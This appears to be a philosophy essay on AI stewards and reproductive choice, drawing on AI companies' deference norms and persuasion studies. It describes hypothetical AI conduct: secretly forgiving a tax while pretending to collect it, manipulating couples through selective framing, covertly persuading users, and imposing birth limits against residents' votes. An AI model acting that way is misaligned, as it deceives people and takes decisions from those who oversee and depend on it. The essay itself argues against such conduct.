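To separate the objections to cruelty from the objections to control, suppose that a steward gives everyone a perfect contraceptive before they are old enough to conceive. It is painless, reversible and has no side effects. In one version, the steward switches it off for anyone who asks. In another, the steward stops granting these requests once the year's quota of births is full.

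The version on request would prevent nearly all unintended pregnancies, and the deaths and abortions that follow from some of them. It would have helped Anita Devi, the farmer's wife in Bihar who had more children than she wanted, although her husband and mother-in-law might have pressed her to ask.

Requiring people to ask before having a child would also lower the birth rate, even if the steward never refused anyone. Suppose women would otherwise have 2.3 children on average, 0.4 of them unplanned. If none of the unplanned children were born, fertility would fall to 1.9. If half of them had only come earlier than planned, and their parents later asked to have a child, it would be 2.1. The steward could push it lower by making people wait longer for an answer, since a woman of 40 who has to wait three years may never conceive. How much freedom people have under this policy therefore depends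 on how easy the request is.

Who controls the switch turns out to matter more than how the contraceptive works:

| Objection | Each person has a switch | The steward grants every request | The steward applies a quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| It alters bodies without consent | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| It stops people having children they want | Answered | Answered if requests are quick | Survives |
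| It puts people in the steward's power | Answered if the steward cannot override the switch | Survives | Survives |
| It makes disobedience impossible | Answered | Survives | Survives |
| One fault could end all births | Mostly answered | Survives | Survives |

The first objection applies in every column because a painless contraceptive can still be given without consent. The default contraceptive would suspend an ability that many people consider central to their lives, whereas fluoride in drinking water protects teeth without taking away anything most people want to do. A defender might still compare the two, since many governments add fluoride without asking each person. The obvious answer is to offer the contraceptive to everyone and let them decline. It would then no longer be a default, but it would still prevent most unintended pregnancies if people liked it.

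Giving each person a switch removes most of the steward's power, provided the steward cannot override the switch. *Domination and Subordination* distinguishes an agent that can already interfere from the possibility that some agent might later become able to. A steward that could lock the device remotely could already interfere. The danger would be more remote if the steward had to build new devices and fit them against resistance, though a steward strong enough to treat everyone once could probably do so again.

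Perfect enforcement also prevents disobedience, which can push a government to correct a bad policy. Villagers' resistance helped push China to relax its rural limit in 1984. Under a quota enforced by contraception, people could still protest but could not defy the quota by having a child, so a ruler who ignored protests would face no other pressure to change.

A universal default is also fragile. If the steward broke down, nobody could have a child until someone repaired it. If that took ten years, most women who were 35 at the time of the breakdown would have lost their chance. Devices that stopped working after three years unless their users renewed them would be much safer.

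The case for a quota is strongest in a space settlement that is already full, where fines would be too unreliable. If the founders had all agreed to the contraceptive before they left Earth, they could hardly complain that the steward had imposed it. But their children would not have agreed to it, and they would have no way to refuse unless a ship could take them elsewhere.

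## How an AI should defer to people's reproductive choices

A deference norm is a rule for when an AI should follow people's own decisions even if it judges another decision better. AI companies already publish such norms for their models. They wrote them for assistants, not rulers, but these norms can also be tested on a steward.

### What the companies' rules require

Anthropic trains its AI model, Claude, on a description of how it should think and behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) asks the model to respect a user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview", and to care about people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. For example, if a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is poor, Claude may object, but should then fix it the programmer's way.

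Askell and colleagues rank support for human oversight above everything else in their document, including ethics. A model should not undermine people with proper authority to stop it, even if it is confident in its reasoning, because training is imperfect and the model could have bad values or mistaken views that people need to find and correct. They apply this ranking to "the current period" of AI development. If researchers learned to verify an AI's values, this reason for leaving reproductive choices to people would weaken, although Pettit's objection to a kind master would not.

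OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five underlying values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI writes that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone really wants or "what future society should choose". The model may point out consequences that a person has overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. A steward that followed this rule could not limit births on the ground that people would agree if they knew more.

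Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's passage on autonomy mentions births. Anthropic's example is a request to fix a software bug, and OpenAI's is an angry email that the sender might regret. Having a child is less clearly within a person's own life and purview, because it also involves a partner and creates someone who had no say.

OpenAI and Anthropic also oppose concentrated power. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) rejects a future in which a few people control AI, and Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that Claude must not "kill or disempower" humanity.

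### A question about having a child

Suppose a woman of 34 asks an assistant whether she should have a child. Under either company's rules, it should help her think it through and leave the decision to her. It can tell her how quickly fertility declines and what childcare costs where she lives. If she worries about the climate, it can tell her that one birth makes very little difference. It should not present it as settled that the world needs more people, or fewer, because philosophers still disagree about this.

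A woman may have told her AI assistant three years ago that she never wanted children. Mowshowitz reports that under the new Spec, models should use what they know about a person without overgeneralizing from it. Her remark is worth remembering, but she is allowed to change her mind.

Deferring to a user's reproductive choices is harder when someone else has set up the assistant. Anthropic lets operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, make reasonable decisions about those products without explaining them. A fertility clinic can reasonably limit its assistant to discussing treatment. An employer that told its AI assistant to talk female staff out of having children would be turning the assistant against the people using it. A ministry that uses an assistant to encourage births falls in between. Governments have long run public campaigns about family size, so the main question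 is whether a woman using the assistant knows that she is hearing the ministry's view.

### A request for a forecast

Song Jian's population forecast for China helped to justify a one-child limit, even though such forecasts look like routine work. An AI asked for a similar forecast should state its fertility assumption at the top and show how much the result changes at other fertility rates. If officials ask for the ideal population, the AI should give several answers and explain which theory of value leads to each.

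An AI should not alter a forecast even if it expects officials to use the accurate one as an excuse for sterilizing people. A false forecast would deceive the policy's opponents as well as the officials, and the AI would be making the decision for them. It would do better to give the true forecast, along with the evidence from Kerala and Bangladesh that births can fall without force, and then refuse to help with the sterilizations.

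### A request to enforce quotas

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets red lines against ever using the company's models to facilitate severe harms such as crimes against humanity. Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged in the 2026 version. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, counts enforced sterilization as a crime against humanity when it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The red lines therefore cover only the worst cases, and not policies such as a tax on third births.

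Enforcing a quota involves many separate jobs, and an AI can accept some and refuse others. It might calculate a tax that an elected parliament had passed but refuse to search medical records for unauthorized pregnancies. Mowshowitz notes that the new Spec forbids using delegation to get around a prohibition, so an assistant that is forbidden to schedule forced operations also cannot pass the job to another program.

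The power to refuse matters because an AI would replace the clerks and police officers who sometimes refused or looked away. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that *Claude's Constitution* compares the model's right to refuse with a soldier's right not to fire on peaceful protesters. But the article objects that the constitution doesn't govern the version of Claude that Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense. Anthropic says it wrote the document for its general-access models and that some specialized models don't fully fit it.

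In February 2026 the department demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused and kept two restrictions, one of them on fully autonomous weapons. A birth quota is lawful in the country that enacts it, so an AI available for all lawful purposes would have to enforce one.

An AI that refuses to collect the tax should do so openly. If it secretly forgave the tax while pretending to collect it, it would be making population policy by itself, and neither parliament nor the taxpayers could correct it.

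### An AI that controls what people need to live

If one AI supplies everyone's food, water and housing, it has to do more than follow people's reproductive choices, because people who are afraid of losing their home will choose whatever they think the AI prefers. The AI would also have to supply these necessities regardless of its opinion of their family size, and people would have to believe that it would continue to do so.

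Even then, the AI would have to decide how much to add for each child. If a child costs 60 a month and the household receives 60 more, parents neither gain nor lose. Adding 40 would discourage births, and adding 80 would encourage them. Any amount has some influence, since even 60 favours parents compared with a system in which they pay for their own children. People should therefore set the amount by a vote, and they need some way to take control of the supplies if the AI ignores them.

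The companies' objections to concentrated power are reasons not to build such a steward. A ban on disempowering people doesn't specify how an AI that already feeds everyone should treat a family with six children.

### How persuasive AI is

A steward could also change the number of births just by talking to people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in almost 19,000 conversations. Most participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

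| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with the unrelated chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them.

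Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. People could barely tell which claims were false, and inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones.

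In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity.

These effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. They also could not detect any effect on a new donation decision.

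A chatbot's persuasion is also much weaker when it has to fit into ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group had a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

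They conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence that the strong effects in studies have appeared in the real world. These findings are less reassuring about a steward, because if everyone had to talk to it to get housing or medical care, it could start an argument at any time.

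Advice that isn't meant to persuade seems to influence people less. In the experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 people decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred advice from ChatGPT to advice from another person, but neither kind changed how they split the money.

### What a small slant could do to births

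Advice can favor one choice without anyone intending it. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them talk to an AI about inflation for up to five minutes. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back. The conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. An assistant that gives the same cautious advice to couples wondering whether they can afford a baby could discourage births, even if it never expresses an opinion about population.

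None of these experiments measured decisions about children, so any figure for births is speculative. At the world's average birth rate, a billion people of all ages have about 16 million babies a year. The table assumes that an AI's slant would prevent the same share of births as the share of opinions that shifted in the experiment with the secret chatbot.

| Share of births prevented | Fewer births a year among a billion people | Size of a generation after ten generations, if the slant reached everyone and never stopped |
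|---|---|---|
| 1% (secret persuasion) | 160,000 | 90% of what it would have been |
| 21% (one open conversation) | 3.4 million | 9% of what it would have been |

The figure in the lower row is surely far too high, because it's easier to change someone's answer in a survey than their mind about having a child. The figure in the upper row might be too high as well. But the tendency of persuasion to fade protects people less here than in politics, because a voter can vote differently next time, while a person who has had a child or been sterilized cannot undo it.

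A company could test its model for bias by giving it thousands of invented users who differ only in income, religion or nationality, and comparing how often it encourages them to have children. This would reveal unequal treatment, but not whether the model was too encouraging or too discouraging on average. A better test would follow real users for years and check whether those who took the AI's advice came closer to the family size they wanted.

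### Persuasion and manipulation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. This standard would allow a steward to argue honestly for smaller families. But the steward could also manipulate people without saying anything false. For example, it might mention housing costs only to couples it wanted to discourage from having children, and loneliness in old age only to couples it wanted to encourage.

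One remedy is for the steward to disclose its aim before it tries to persuade anyone. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this on 60 British policy issues and found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade reduced its effect on every issue, by at least 2 points. Some of its influence must therefore have depended on people not knowing that it was trying to persuade them. Disclosure could also make people dismiss good arguments, but that seems a smaller harm than hidden persuasion when the subject is whether to have a child.

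Just knowing that they are talking to a machine doesn't protect people in the same way. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI wrote every reply but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little hope of changing its mind, and it persuaded them more.

The steward could also write at human length and speed, which removed the AI's advantage over debaters, but people would then learn less. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned were about 12 points lower when the AI was slowed down, and someone deciding about fertility treatment might want all the information available. A reasonable rule is for the steward to answer fully when people ask and to be brief when it raises the subject itself.

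### Whose decision to follow

An AI can't simply defer to people when they disagree with each other. Suppose 70% of islanders vote to tax third births, and a couple expecting their third child ask their household assistant for help. A rule about whether the assistant obeys its maker, operator or user doesn't determine whether it should side with the couple or the majority. The assistant could act as a lawyer would and explain the law and every exemption, without hiding the birth or reporting the couple. If the majority had voted for compulsory abortion instead, acting like a lawyer would not be enough, and helping the woman leave the island would be easier to defend than obeying the law.

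Future people can't give an AI instructions, so an AI that only follows instructions will favour the living whenever the two groups' interests conflict. But if the AI speaks for future people, it can justify overruling the living in almost any conflict, because the people born in all later centuries will usually outnumber them. Eckersley's proposal to leave contested comparisons undecided would stop the AI from settling these conflicts by adding up numbers, but somebody would still have to decide whose interests come first.

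Gheaus's argument from duties to living children offers a partial solution. A human trustee could represent those children and have the power to demand a second vote on any decision that used up their water. This would ensure that future interests were represented without letting the steward veto people's decisions.

### Three norms in a sealed habitat

Three deference norms differ over when an AI may take part in constraining births:

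- **Never constrain.** The AI gives information and free services and takes no part in fines, quotas or compulsion.
- **Constrain only under law.** It may enforce a limit that the people affected have made and can repeal.
- **Constrain to prevent catastrophe.** It may also impose a limit by itself if disaster is otherwise nearly certain.

Suppose a sealed habitat can support 12,000 people. Its population is 10,000 and growing by 1% a year, so it will be full in about 18 years. A new module for 3,000 people would add another 22 years.

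If the growth rate falls steadily to zero, it averages half the present rate over the decline, so the remaining room lasts twice as long. Residents therefore have about 37 years to stop growth if they start slowing it today, but only six if they wait until three years before the habitat is full.

A limit on new pregnancies would also have to start earlier than it might seem, because women who were already pregnant when it began would give birth over the next nine months. At the present growth rate, those births would add about 90 people after subtracting deaths, so the limit would have to start by the time the population reached 11,910.

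| Stage | Never constrain | Constrain only under law | Constrain to prevent catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 years (10,000 to 11,000 people) | Forecasts, free contraception, plans for a new module | The same, plus any tax or tradable entitlements that residents vote for | No more than residents vote for |
| Years 10 to 17 (11,000 to 11,800) | The same, with stronger warnings and help for people who want to leave | The AI may ask for a vote but must accept the result | Preparations, but no limit of its own while building, leaving or voting could still work |
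| The last few months before 11,910 | The same | An emergency limit, if residents pass one | A temporary limit, if everything else has failed |
| Full | Evacuation, if there are ships | Evacuation, and whatever limit residents have passed | Evacuation, and the limit until there is room |

All three norms allow the measures that would work best in the first ten years. They differ only if the residents do nothing for more than a decade.

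Never constraining births is a good rule for an assistant on Earth, where people can pass and enforce laws without its help. In the habitat, the same rule could let a few hundred couples use up air that everyone else's children need. The rule also gives the AI more power than it seems to, because an AI that runs the only tax system overrules residents if it refuses to collect a tax they voted for.

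Enforcing only laws that people can repeal fits both companies' emphasis on human control, but for repeal to be a real option, the law could not allow irreversible operations. Residents must also choose the law themselves. A steward that out-argues champion debaters could talk them into almost any limit, and much of that support might be gone ten months later. Two votes about a year apart, with people arguing against the limit, would show whether the support lasts.

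The catastrophe norm covers cases where voting fails, but it works only if false alarms are very rare. Suppose 1,000 habitats each have a steward that follows this norm, and 10 of the habitats are heading for disaster. If the stewards recognize all 10 but also raise a false alarm in 2% of the others, they will impose about 30 limits, about 20 of them unnecessary. Residents who expect the steward to rescue them also have less reason to vote for an unpopular limit in time.

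The steward would have to restrict the means as well. In a full habitat, where fines are too unreliable, it would need something like a reversible contraceptive. If the danger were instead that too few children would grow up to run the machinery, the equivalent would be forced pregnancy, which is much worse and can't be reversed. The steward would also have far less excuse for it, because a shortage of workers takes about twenty years to develop, which leaves time to recruit people or build machines.

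The founders could get most of the benefit of the catastrophe norm by passing an emergency law in advance. For example, a limit could take effect once the population reached 11,500, in year 14, and human engineers had checked both the population and the air supply. It would lapse after a year unless residents renewed it. Four years would remain at the current growth rate, so residents would have about eight years to stop growth if they slowed it steadily.

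Residents might still repeal the emergency law and refuse every alternative. Under Anthropic's ranking of oversight, the AI would have to accept their decision even if it were sure that people would die, including children who had no vote. That is a terrible result, but an AI that may overrule people whenever it is certain will also overrule them when it is certain and wrong. Residents can measure the air themselves and have every reason to act on what they find. If they have checked the figures and still refuse, they most likely know of a solution that the steward has missed or ruled out.
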